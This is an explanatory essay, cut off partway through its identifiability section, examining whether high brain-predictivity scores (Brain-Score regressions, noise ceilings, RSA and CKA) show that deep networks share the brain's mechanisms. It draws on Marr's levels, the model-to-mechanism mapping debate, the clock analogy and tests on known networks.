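# Do high brain-predictivity scores show that deep networks share human mechanisms?

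## How is a brain-predictivity score computed, and where did the practice come from?

A brain-predictivity score measures how well the internal activity of an artificial neural network predicts recordings from a human or animal brain. To compute one, researchers present the same stimuli (pictures, sounds or sentences) to the network and to the brain, fit a statistical mapping from the network's activity to the brain's responses, and test the mapping on stimuli left out of the fitting. Since 2018 a public platform, Brain-Score, has ranked networks by such scores and by comparisons of behaviour, and people in the field often call high-ranking networks "brain-like". But a network may predict a brain's responses either because it works as the brain does or because its activity follows some other property of the stimuli that happens to vary with those responses.

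### Networks and recordings

A deep network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. In a network for vision, the first layer takes in the pixel values of an image. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, for example one that sets negative values to zero. The next layer takes the results as input. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right label, such as "chair", for most training images. Researchers mostly compute predictivity scores from the layers before the last. For any image, the activity of a layer is a list of numbers, one per unit, and researchers can read the whole list exactly.

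Brain activity is harder to measure than a network's activity. In monkeys, experimenters implant arrays of fine electrodes, each of which picks up the electrical spikes of one or a few neurons near its tip. The response to an image is the rate of spikes in a short window after the image appears. In people, most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. fMRI divides the brain into voxels, small blocks a few millimetres across, and each voxel pools the activity of a very large number of neurons. For scoring, each electrode site or voxel gives one number per image.

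The usual target in vision is inferotemporal (IT) cortex. Visual signals pass from area V1 at the back of the brain through V2 and V4 to IT, a route called the ventral stream. V1 neurons respond to edges, while IT neurons respond to more complex shapes and tolerate changes in an object's position, size and pose. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, trained simple classifiers on recordings from both V4 and IT. Classifiers using IT responses performed about as well as human observers even when the objects varied a great deal, but those using V4 responses quickly fell below human performance as variation increased.

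### From images to a score

The benchmark that launched the platform in 2018 shows the procedure. In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 2,560 grey-scale images, each with a computer-rendered object pasted on an unrelated natural background. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, about 50 times, and the experimenters averaged the firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after onset. For 168 IT neurons, this gives a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. The same images then go through the network, and the activity of one layer gives a second table with the same rows and one column per unit.

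The next step is a regression for each neuron:

$$y = Xw + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ holds the neuron's responses to the images, $X$ the layer's activity, $w$ one weight per unit, and $\varepsilon$ the part that the units cannot account for. A fitted mapping of this kind is an encoding model. Layers usually have far more units than there are images, so an unrestricted regression could fit the training images perfectly and predict nothing else. Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights:

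$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

A larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights closer to zero. Partial least squares (PLS) instead builds a small number of new variables, called components, and predicts the neural responses from them. Each component is a weighted sum of units, chosen to vary strongly with the responses. Schrimpf and colleagues compressed each layer to 1,000 dimensions before using PLS with 25 components.

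The fitted weights now have to predict responses to images that played no part in the fitting. In the usual arrangement the analyst splits the images into ten parts, fits on nine, tests on the tenth, and rotates until each part has served as the test. The measure of success is the Pearson correlation between the predicted responses $\hat{y}$ and the recorded ones:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2 \, \sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}}$$

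Even a perfect model would fall short of $r = 1$, because a neuron does not respond identically each time the same image appears. The noise ceiling is the highest score that the reliability of the recordings allows. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, write it, for responses averaged over $n$ repeats, as

$$NC = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 / n}}$$

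where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance that the stimuli produce and $\sigma_\eta^2$ the variance of the noise on a single trial. More repeats shrink the noise term and raise the ceiling. If the noise that survives averaging is as large as the signal, the ceiling is about 0.71.

What remains is to combine the neurons into one number. *Brain-Score* took the median over neurons, because the values do not follow a normal distribution, and then the mean over the train-test splits. The authors repeated this for many layers and reported the best one for each brain region. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) sets out the platform's IT metric in one line, with $r_{j,f}$ for the correlation at site $j$ in fold $f$:

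$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{0.82} \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{f=1}^{10} \operatorname{median}_j \, r_{j,f}$$

Other groups divide each neuron's correlation by that neuron's own ceiling before averaging. If researchers use the same recordings to pick the best layer and to report its score, the score will be slightly too high, and a network with many candidate layers has more chances to benefit from this.

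### What the normalised number means

Suppose a layer predicts a neuron's held-out responses with a correlation of 0.42, and the noise ceiling is 0.70. The normalised score is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the network explains 0.42² ≈ 0.18 of the total variance, and the ceiling is 0.70² = 0.49. The network therefore explains 36% of the variance that can be explained, not 60%. The same network on the same data scores 0.60 if the score uses correlation and 0.36 if it uses variance explained.

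Yamins and colleagues reported scores as explained variance, while the 2018 Brain-Score preprint reported them as correlations. An example later published with the Brain-Score software has a raw correlation of 0.225, a ceiling of 0.816 and a final score of 0.076. Dividing the correlation by the ceiling gives 0.276, and squaring that gives the final score.

The ceiling can also be wrong. A common way to estimate it is to split the repeats into two halves, correlate the two average responses, and correct for each half holding only half the data. Maier and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by van Bree and colleagues, point out that the resulting reliability is a limit on explained variance, and that analysts often mistake it for the limit on the correlation, which is its square root. This mistake makes networks look better than they are. If the 0.70 in the example were a reliability of this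 kind, the proper ceiling would be 0.84 and the normalised score 0.50. The difference also affects published scores. The 2018 preprint gives 0.817 as the ceiling for its IT data and describes it as a corrected split-half correlation. The best network's raw IT score of 0.606 becomes 0.74 when divided by 0.817, and 0.67 when divided by the square root of 0.817.

Maier and colleagues also compared the common estimators on simulated data, where they knew the true ceiling, and on human fMRI and EEG recordings. When the repeats come from different people, or from sessions in which the brain responds a little differently, the estimators underestimate the ceiling and so inflate the normalised score. For such cases they recommend an interval from the raw score to the normalised one. In the example above, that interval would be 0.42 to 0.60, which is much less precise than scores appear on most leaderboards.

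The standard ceiling includes everything repeatable in one individual's responses, including quirks that other individuals don't share. Schrimpf and colleagues noted in 2018 that no single model can be expected to match every monkey's neurons, and some researchers now prefer a ceiling based on how well one brain predicts another.

### Comparing whole patterns: RSA and CKA

Regression is not the only way to compare a network with a brain. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) leaves individual neurons aside and asks which images each system treats as alike. For every pair of images $i$ and $j$, the analyst computes a distance between the two patterns of activity, often one minus their correlation:

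$$D_{ij} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of all the units in response to image $i$. A hundred images give 4,950 such distances. The analyst builds one table for the network and one for the brain, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two, usually Spearman's rank correlation.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) condenses a similar comparison into one formula. Let $X$ be the network's activity and $Y$ the brain's, with the mean of every column removed. Linear CKA is

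$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value runs from 0 to 1. The formula amounts to comparing two tables of pairwise similarities between images, which is why CKA and RSA are close relatives.

RSA and CKA differ from regression mainly in that their standard forms don't fit any weights. For example, a layer might have 1,000 units, 20 that follow the shape of the object and 980 that follow the texture of the background, while a patch of IT follows shape alone. A regression can put its weight on the 20 useful units and predict the patch well. RSA and CKA use all 1,000 units, so texture dominates the comparison and the score is low. Regression therefore tests whether a weighted sum can extract the information from the layer, while RSA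 and CKA test whether the layer as a whole arranges the images as the brain does. RSA and CKA are also symmetric, whereas with regression a network may predict a brain well even though the brain predicts the network badly.

Researchers sometimes combine the two approaches. Yamins and colleagues reported that their model's distance table came close to the noise ceiling for IT, but they built that table from the model's predicted IT responses, after the regression, so the close match is partly due to the fitting.

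### The 2014 result

The modern practice goes back largely to that 2014 paper. At the time, models predicted individual neurons fairly well in V1 but not in V4 or IT. Yamins and colleagues generated thousands of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They measured how well each network sorted objects into eight categories and how well it predicted the responses of 168 IT sites in two macaques. The correlation between the two measures was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly drawn settings and 0.78 among 2,043 networks optimised for categorisation, even though the optimisation used no neural data.

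They then built a stronger four-layer network and tuned it on objects and backgrounds that were not in the test images. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. The layer below was the best predictor of V4, at 51.7%, so the order of the layers matched the order of the brain areas.

A network might predict IT only because both distinguish object categories, such as faces and chairs. As a control, the researchers scored a hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of the category labels. It predicted IT above chance but clearly less well than the network did, so category information cannot fully explain the network's score. The control does not test for other properties that the network and IT might both follow, such as texture or the outline of the object.

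Yamins and colleagues concluded that "biological performance optimization directly shaped neural mechanisms." Their evidence more firmly supports the narrower claim that, within one family of networks, training for object recognition is an efficient way to find features that predict IT. About half of the explainable variance at single sites remained unexplained.

### Brain-Score and its stated aim

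Image-recognition networks improved quickly after 2014. Schrimpf and colleagues, a group centred on James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT, set up Brain-Score to find out whether these networks were also becoming better models of the brain. Its composite score was meant to rate any network on "how similar it is to the brain's mechanisms for core object recognition", meaning the rapid recognition of an object in a brief glance. They reasoned that the networks most similar to the brain in function would also contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. The preprint assumes this claim, which is the one in dispute, and none of the benchmark's parts tests it.

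The first composite was the plain average of a V4 predictivity score, an IT predictivity score and a behavioural score. The behavioural score used data from 1,472 people, who saw each image for 100 milliseconds and chose which of two objects had appeared. A network scores well if it tends to misclassify the same images that people do, so a network that never errs would not get a perfect score. The table gives results for some of the 25 networks, with the neural scores as raw correlations.

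| Network | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | .663 | .606 | .378 | .549 |
| CORnet-S | .650 | .600 | .382 | .544 |
| ResNet-101 | .653 | .585 | .389 | .542 |
| PNASNet | .644 | .590 | .351 | .528 |
| VGG-19 | .672 | .566 | .338 | .525 |
| AlexNet | .631 | .589 | .245 | .488 |
| Noise ceiling | .892 | .817 | .497 | |

Across all 25 networks, IT predictivity ranges only from .542 to .606, while the behavioural score ranges from .180 to .389. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, predicts IT slightly better than ResNet-101 but ranks far below it because its behavioural score is lower. A high rank on this first leaderboard therefore depended at least as much on matching errors as on matching neural activity.

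The preprint also reports a correlation of .92 between accuracy and composite score among networks with less than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Above 70%, there was no significant correlation. PNASNet was the most accurate network in the group, at 82.9%, but ranked thirteenth on composite score. The preprint describes the scoring system as far from complete and cautions that a higher score does not explain why one model is better than another.

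Two years later, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) made the case for the platform in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*. They argued that neuroscience had produced many small models, each fitted to one experiment, and that only a shared set of tests could show which model accounts for a whole domain such as vision. A candidate model must take images as input, have its internal parts assigned to particular brain regions, and be tested on the same tasks as the human or animal subjects. Six benchmarks were in use at the time. All benchmarks count equally because the team saw no principled way to weight them differently.

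In that paper, "neurally mechanistic" means only that a model consists entirely of artificial neurons and their connections. By this definition, every network on the leaderboard is a mechanistic hypothesis, whatever its score, and the benchmarks are used to weed out the inaccurate ones. The authors recognised that developers might tune their models to the tests, so they proposed limiting submissions and regularly adding new benchmarks. They added that a model that kept passing new tests would be a success.

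CORnet-S is an example of a network built for the benchmark. Most leading networks had dozens or hundreds of layers and no obvious counterpart to the few areas of the ventral stream. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) designed a network with four areas that stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT. The last three are recurrent, meaning that each feeds its output back into itself, for two or four passes in all. The team chose the number of passes partly by the resulting scores. CORnet-S came second on the three-part composite in 2018. The 2019 paper added a fourth part, which compares how long the network and monkey IT take to identify an object, and CORnet-S came first on that version. The team also collected tests with new monkeys and new images to check that the network had not merely fitted the benchmark.

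### The spread of the method, and the platform in 2026

Researchers extended the method from vision to hearing in 2018 and to language in the following years, replacing images with text or speech and monkey recordings with human ones. Language scores sometimes exceed the estimated noise ceiling, and Maier and colleagues suspect this is because the ceiling estimates are flawed.

The Algonauts Project has run a series of public contests in predicting human brain responses since 2019. The 2023 contest used fMRI responses to natural scenes, and the 2025 contest used films. The 2025 leaderboard has stayed open since the contest ended and had 27 entries on 10 November 2026, according to *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026). Entrants may combine several models, so a high rank is harder to interpret as evidence about any single network than a high rank on Brain-Score.

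Brain-Score is still active and much larger than in 2018. MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page describes a joint project with the Swiss university EPFL, where Schrimpf now works, that covers vision and language and uses dozens of datasets. In 2024 the project offered $10,000 in prizes for new benchmarks, including ones that expose current models' shortcomings (Brain-Score, 2024). The vision leaderboard still combines neural and behavioural scores and lists separate results for V1, V2, V4 and IT. The core procedure has changed little. BERG's *brainscore_vision*, a software package that simulates neural responses using hundreds of the platform's networks, fits a PLS regression from one layer per region. For IT, it uses the same 168 neurons as the 2018 preprint. The person who submits a network now names the layer for each region.

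These comparisons have also grown larger, with Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf comparing more than 600 models on eight datasets from four kinds of recording. The gaps between models remain small, however. *Traversing the solution space* changed one network's IT score by more than the spread between seven architectures, while barely changing the network's outputs.

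## What would it mean for a network and a brain to share a mechanism?

The claim that a network "works like the brain" can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

| Claim | What has to match | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Responses to the same stimuli, errors included | Behavioural scores |
| Same information | The stimulus properties that an analyst can read out from the activity | Decoding, regression scores |
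| Same representational geometry | Which stimuli each system treats as alike | RSA, CKA |
| Same algorithm | The steps from input to answer, and their order | Controlled experiments, interventions |
| Same parts and wiring | The components and the connections between them | Anatomy, recordings from single cells, interventions |

Two systems can agree on the upper rows of the table and differ on the lower ones. For example, two programs can return the same sorted list using different algorithms. One may repeatedly swap neighbouring items, while the other splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. A system can also hold information it never uses. IT responses carry an object's position and size as well as its category. A network trained only to name objects might hold the same information in one of its layers even if its answers do not depend on it.

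The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of such differences in his 1982 book *Vision*. He held that one can describe an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and what steps turn one into the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. An abacus and a pocket calculator both solve the problem of addition, but with different algorithms and different parts.

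In Marr's terms, shared behaviour belongs mostly to the computational level, and shared parts and wiring belong to the implementational level. The algorithmic level covers both representations and the steps that operate on them, but shared information and shared geometry concern only the representations. A high predictivity score by itself therefore supports only the claim that a weighted sum of a layer's units carries much of the information in a brain area's responses. Claims about the algorithm or the parts need further argument.

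### The mapping requirement

Philosophers of neuroscience have mostly discussed that further argument in terms of mechanisms. Carl Craver and others argued that explaining a capacity means identifying the parts involved, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the capacity. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into a test for models, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement (3M). The variables in the model must correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. On this view, a model that fails the test does not explain a phenomenon, even if it describes or predicts it very accurately.

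The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse shows what the requirement adds to prediction. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted its equations closely to voltage changes in the squid's giant axon. Craver argued that the model was still not a full mechanistic explanation, because nobody had identified what terms such as "activation" stood for in the cell. Another philosopher, Arnon Levy, replied that biologists deliberately leave out such detail, and for good reason. Better predictions would not have settled the dispute, but both sides accept that the model is mechanistic once its variables stand for parts of the ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane.

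A strict reading of the requirement seems to rule out deep networks as models of the brain. Their units do not spike or divide into excitatory and inhibitory types, and most neuroscientists doubt that brains learn by the method used to train these networks.

### A version that allows abstraction

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, defend deep networks while keeping the requirement. Rosa Cao is a philosopher, and Daniel Yamins led the 2014 study that started the modern practice. They argue that every mechanistic model leaves something out, so the question is which details it may omit. Their answer, 3M++, adds two conditions to the original test.

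One condition is that the model must run, which means taking the same kind of input as the animal, such as the pixels of an image, and producing the behaviour of interest on new inputs. The right level of description is the least detailed one at which the model can still do this. A diagram with one box for each brain area is too coarse, because it cannot take in a photograph and produce an answer. For rapid object recognition, Cao and Yamins choose the level of firing rates, at which a neuron does the same kind of computation as a unit in a network. They point out that experimenters already work at this level when they average spikes over time and over repeated trials, so a model that ignores individual spikes leaves out no more than those averages do.

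The other condition, transform similarity, concerns how to match the model's parts to the brain's. No two monkeys have the same neurons, and an IT neuron in one animal usually has no exact partner in another. To say that two monkeys share an organisation in IT at all, researchers need a rule for translating between them. The usual rule is linear:

$$n_i^{T}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_{ji}\, n_j^{S}(x)$$

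Here $n_i^{T}(x)$ is the response of neuron $i$ in the target animal to image $x$, $n_j^{S}(x)$ is the response of neuron $j$ in the source animal, and the weights $a_{ji}$ are the same for all images. Cao and Yamins propose that the kind of rule that relates one animal to another should also relate the model to an animal. On this view, the regression behind a predictivity score, which critics often call mere curve-fitting, is the same step that anyone must take to compare two monkeys. So a model should only have to predict a monkey as well as another monkey does.

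A linear rule is stricter than it may sound, because nonlinear operations separate successive brain areas. A weighted sum of V4 neurons therefore should not in general reproduce IT. In the available recordings, corresponding areas in two animals resemble each other under linear mapping more than V4 and IT do within one animal. Cao and Yamins treat the linear rule as provisional, since no experiment had recorded enough neurons to settle the question when they wrote. They also suggest that it may be too loose for IT, which contains large groups of neurons that respond to faces, because a weighted sum can make a rare kind of unit look common. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, have since tried to measure the proper rule from data, and they require the mapping to work in both directions between model and brain.

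The two conditions exclude some accurate models. Other researchers trained a seven-layer network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and it performed well on held-out data. Cao and Yamins do not accept it as a mechanistic model of the cell, because its layers and weights correspond to nothing inside the cell. The network and the cell would match only if we reduced each to a single box, and neither of those reduced versions would run. For the same reason, Cao and Yamins reject networks that predict how proteins fold. So even these defenders of deep networks agree that success on held-out data does not establish a shared mechanism.

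Cao and Yamins argue that convolutional networks of the ventral stream do better. These networks run on images and have roughly as many layers as the pathway has areas, in the same order from V1 to IT. Cao and Yamins start from the 2014 result for IT, which they express as a correlation of about 0.7. Citing unpublished work, they estimate that one monkey predicts another with a correlation of about 0.8, and they give the networks a normalised correlation of 0.93, or 87% of the variance. Simply dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives 0.88, or about 78%. They call the remaining gap "not just a mere trifle" and say that closing it will probably require models with feedback connections.

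They conclude that deep networks can, in some circumstances, be reasonably good abstract mechanistic models. The mechanism they have in mind is a series of stages, each made of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, that together produce rapid object recognition. They do not claim that the brain learns as the networks do, and they doubt that brains have an algorithm in Marr's sense, with a few steps that a person could write down and understand. Their description does not specify which image features the stages use to recognise objects. A network that recognised objects by texture and a monkey that recognised them by shape could both fit it. Transform similarity could distinguish the two, but only if the test images included objects whose texture did not match their shape.

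### Hard tasks and few solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that a network trained by engineers could end up with a mechanism like the brain's because a hard task has few solutions. A great many different networks could tell a circle from a square on a plain grey background. Sorting photographs into a thousand categories, whatever the position, size and lighting of the object, is much harder. They call one task harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second, so the solutions to the harder task are a subset of the solutions to the easier one. They call this inverse relation between difficulty and the number of solutions the contravariance principle. If evolution and network training both faced the same hard problem, and few solutions exist, the two probably arrived at similar ones, much as unrelated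 lineages of swimming animals evolved fins.

Cao and Yamins's main evidence is the success of networks trained without neural data. They compare their reasoning to the "no-miracles" argument in the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success at difficult predictions would be an extraordinary coincidence if the theory were badly wrong. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Ronald Giere, the pattern of spots on X-ray photographs strongly supported Watson and Crick's model of DNA because that pattern was likely if the model was right and unlikely if the real structure was very different. Cao and Yamins believe that predicting V4 and IT is difficult in the same way. Untrained networks, shallower networks, older models, the wrong layers of the right network and neurons from other brain areas all predicted a given area less well than the matching layer of a trained deep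 network.

They acknowledge that the argument has limits. A network that solves the task need not resemble the brain, because a feature of the brain may be an accident of ancestry, or evolution may have found one of several quite different solutions. They write that it is an empirical question whether object recognition narrows the possible solutions enough.

The argument also has a gap. A harder task has fewer solutions by definition, but the conclusion holds only if those solutions resemble one another. If ten designs solve an easy task and three of them also solve a hard one, those three may still be very different from each other. The comparisons with weaker models leave a similar gap. Many of those models predict IT badly, which shows that predicting it is not trivial. But most of them could not recognise objects well, so their low scores give little idea of how well a capable network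 with a different mechanism would predict IT.

### Two clocks

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to inferring a shared mechanism from a correlation. They imagine two clocks that look the same and always show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Either clock can be used to tell the time, but opening the digital one would not show how the clockwork is built. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

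Defenders of predictivity scores might reply that a score compares the insides of two systems, whereas the example compares only their faces. But it is easy to extend the example to the inside. Suppose the digital clock stores the minutes as six binary digits, $b_0$ to $b_5$, and the minute wheel of the mechanical clock turns six degrees a minute. The angle of the wheel is then

$$\theta = 6b_0 + 12b_1 + 24b_2 + 48b_3 + 96b_4 + 192b_5$$

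At 37 minutes past the hour, the digits $b_5$, $b_2$ and $b_0$ are 1 and the rest are 0, so the formula gives 192 + 24 + 6 = 222 degrees, which is correct. A regression fitted on enough readings would find these weights and perfectly predict the wheel's angle at times not included in those readings. The prediction works because both the digits and the angle follow the time, even though the clockwork keeps time with wheels and the microchip with binary digits.

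Guest and Martin also identify the error as the logical fallacy of affirming the consequent. It may be true that a model that does what people do will correlate with data from people, but it does not follow that a model that correlates with the data does what people do. They add that researchers treat success and failure differently. A tiny change to a photograph of a panda can lead a network to label it a gibbon, a mistake no person would make. Researchers usually respond to such failures by proposing changes to the network or its training, and seldom conclude that the network does not work as people do.

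Both points reflect what philosophers call underdetermination, the general problem that any set of observations fits more than one explanation. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to the claim that language models have replaced linguistic theory, points out that birds and jets both fly, and that honest students and cheats may get the same grades. It recommends looking for other evidence about what happens inside a system. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) raises the related problem of shortcut learning, in which a model performs well by exploiting accidental correlations in its data.

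The clock example shows that two systems can have different mechanisms and still get a perfect score, but it is less helpful as a guide to how often this happens in vision or language. Keeping time is an easy task in Cao and Yamins's sense, and everything inside both clocks depends on a single quantity, the time. Object recognition depends on many properties of an image at once, so there are more ways for one system's internal states to fail to predict another's.

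### Explaining what, and in what sense?

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "explain". In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and colleagues (2025) call the unqualified question of whether deep neural networks (DNNs) explain the ventral visual system "ill-posed", and they offer five guidelines for asking a better one.

1. Define "explanation". Many neuroscientists want the causal structure of a system. Some philosophers accept models that show why many different systems behave alike, whatever their parts, and others accept simplified models that improve understanding even though they are inaccurate.
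2. Specify the phenomenon. Object recognition, colour vision and the responses of single neurons need different explanations, and a network may help with one and not the others.
3. Specify which features of the model are supposed to hold of the brain. Nobody thinks that a layer has as many units as a brain area has neurons. A researcher may claim that the brain shares the order of the stages without claiming that it shares the learning rule.
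4. Ask how much of the explanation the model supplies. Biologists explain the nerve impulse with several models, including models of channel structure and equations for membrane voltage, and none of them is complete alone.
5. Say what has to be intelligible, and to whom. A person may find the network itself hard to understand, or may understand the network and still not know what the fitted mapping to the brain means.

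The third guideline matters most for predictivity scores because it turns a vague likeness into a claim that an experiment can contradict. Colaço and colleagues cite as an example Sexton and Love, who fed recorded brain activity into a network. Even activity from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when it entered at a late layer. This result counts against the claim that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, but it doesn't bear on other claims about the network.

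The fifth guideline bears on a common complaint, that using a network to model the brain replaces one black box with another. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, traces the complaint to a change in how researchers build models. A hearing researcher used to write one model in which neurons respond to the pitch of a sound, another in which they respond to its timing, and a third that combined the two. Whichever predicted best, the researcher learned something about what the neurons encode. The features of a trained network may predict better than all three, but nobody yet knows what those features are. Thompson notes that the network is still transparent in the sense that researchers can inspect every weight, and that a model that seems unintelligible now may become intelligible later. A network could therefore share the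 brain's mechanism even if nobody can say what that mechanism is.

A network can also be informative without sharing the brain's mechanism. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) distinguish explanations of how something could possibly happen from explanations of how it actually happens. A language model that learns a rule of grammar without built-in grammatical knowledge is evidence against the claim that learning the rule requires such knowledge, regardless of how children learn it. They argue that a model would have to meet Cao and Yamins's two conditions to explain how people actually use language, and they conclude that current language models do not.

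### A high score as evidence

Guest and Martin are right that a high score does not logically entail a shared mechanism. Scientific evidence rarely entails its conclusion, however, and they accept inference to the best explanation as long as there are good explanations to choose from. What matters in practice is how far a high score should raise a person's confidence. Let $M$ stand for the claim that a network and a brain share a mechanism, described at a stated level, and $H$ for a high score. Bayes' theorem gives

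$$P(M \mid H) = \frac{P(H \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(H \mid M)\,P(M) + P(H \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that before seeing the score a researcher gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, and that a network with the brain's mechanism has a 90% chance of scoring high. If networks with different mechanisms score high 60% of the time, then

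$$P(M \mid H) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 0.27$$

If networks that don't share the mechanism score high only 5% of the time, the second product in the denominator falls from 0.48 to 0.04, and the probability that a high-scoring network shares the mechanism rises to about 82%. The table also includes the case in which the mechanism makes no difference to the score, and shows how a low score would affect this probability.

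| Chance that a network with a different mechanism scores high | Confidence after a high score | Confidence after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 5% | 82% | 3% |

The high score is the same in every row, but its value as evidence depends on how unlikely it would be without a shared mechanism. In the middle row, the researcher would learn much more from a low score than from a high one, which is a good reason not to explain low scores away.

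More benchmarks help only if they can expose different kinds of mismatch. In the 60% case, a second high score from an independent test would raise confidence from 27% to 36%. If a high score on the first test guarantees a high score on the second, for example because the same confound drives both, confidence stays at 27%.

Guest and Martin caution that restating a badly formed inference in terms of probabilities does not fix it. But the calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Cao and Yamins believe that networks with different mechanisms would rarely predict the brain well, while in the clock example a different mechanism predicts perfectly. The strength of the evidence also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. A texture-based network shares the brain's mechanism if the claim is only that both have a series of simple stages, but not if the claim is that both recognise objects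 by shape. The same score may therefore be good evidence for the first claim and poor evidence for the second. Researchers can estimate how often a different mechanism scores highly by testing the method on artificial systems whose workings they already know.

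## Can the scores pick out the right model when the answer is known?

Nobody knows the brain's mechanism for certain, so researchers can test predictivity scores on an artificial network whose design they know. They treat the network's activity as if electrodes had recorded it, score several candidate models on how well they predict it, and check whether the candidate with the same design scores highest. If it does, the comparison method has good identifiability.

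### How a linear readout can hide a difference

Suppose that two properties of an image matter, the roundness of the object, $x$, and the roughness of its surface, $y$. One system has a unit for $x$ and a unit for $y$. Another has a unit for $x+y$ and a unit for $x-y$. A neuron in the brain responds as $3x+y$. The system with separate units predicts the neuron with weights of 3 and 1, and the system with mixed units predicts it with weights of 2 and 1:

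$$2(x+y) + 1(x-y) = 3x + y$$

Both predictions are perfect for every possible image, so a larger experiment would not distinguish the two systems. But the systems are organised differently. If an experimenter removes the first unit from each, the system with separate units loses roundness and keeps roughness. The mixed system keeps only the difference between the two properties, which is not enough to recover either one.

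RSA and CKA give the same tie. For two images that differ by $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, the squared distance in the system with separate units is $\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2$. In the mixed system it is

$$(\Delta x + \Delta y)^2 + (\Delta x - \Delta y)^2 = 2(\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2)$$

Every distance grows by the same factor, so the two tables of distances correlate perfectly and CKA equals 1. A linear readout can still reveal some differences. Neither system can perfectly predict a neuron that responds to the product $xy$, because no weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ equals $xy$.

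The same thing can happen in trained networks. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra objective that pushed each unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds of network were right about 98.5% of the time. The RSA score was 0.961 between specialised and ordinary networks and 0.958 among ordinary networks, and CKA was 0.976 in both cases. Yet the specialised networks kept the pathways for different digits more separate, and their accuracy on heavily blurred images was 28%, compared with 32% for the ordinary networks. The difference on blurred images is small, but neither score reflected the change in organisation.

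*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps. It shows mathematically that when nothing ties a network's internal activity closely to its task, RSA scores drift unpredictably as the weights change, even if the network keeps computing exactly the same function. RSA reliably tracks shared function only when additional constraints leave one possible table of similarities. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a defence along these lines, arguing that if two networks are both minimal solutions to a hard task, a linear match between them implies that their individual axes match as well. That would rule out the mixed system in the example above. The defence depends on whether brains and trained networks are minimal solutions.

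### A known network in place of the brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran the substitution test with six well-known networks:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional.
- CORnet-S, the network designed to resemble the ventral stream, is recurrent.
- ViT-B/32 is a transformer. It cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention, in which each patch draws on the others to a degree that depends on their content.
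- MLP-Mixer-B/16 also cuts the image into patches but combines them with fixed learned weights.

Each network served in turn as the target, and all six were scored on how well they predicted it. The candidate with the correct architecture had the same training data as the target but different random starting weights, so it was more like a second animal of the same species than a copy. The exception was MLP-Mixer, whose matching candidate was an exact copy.

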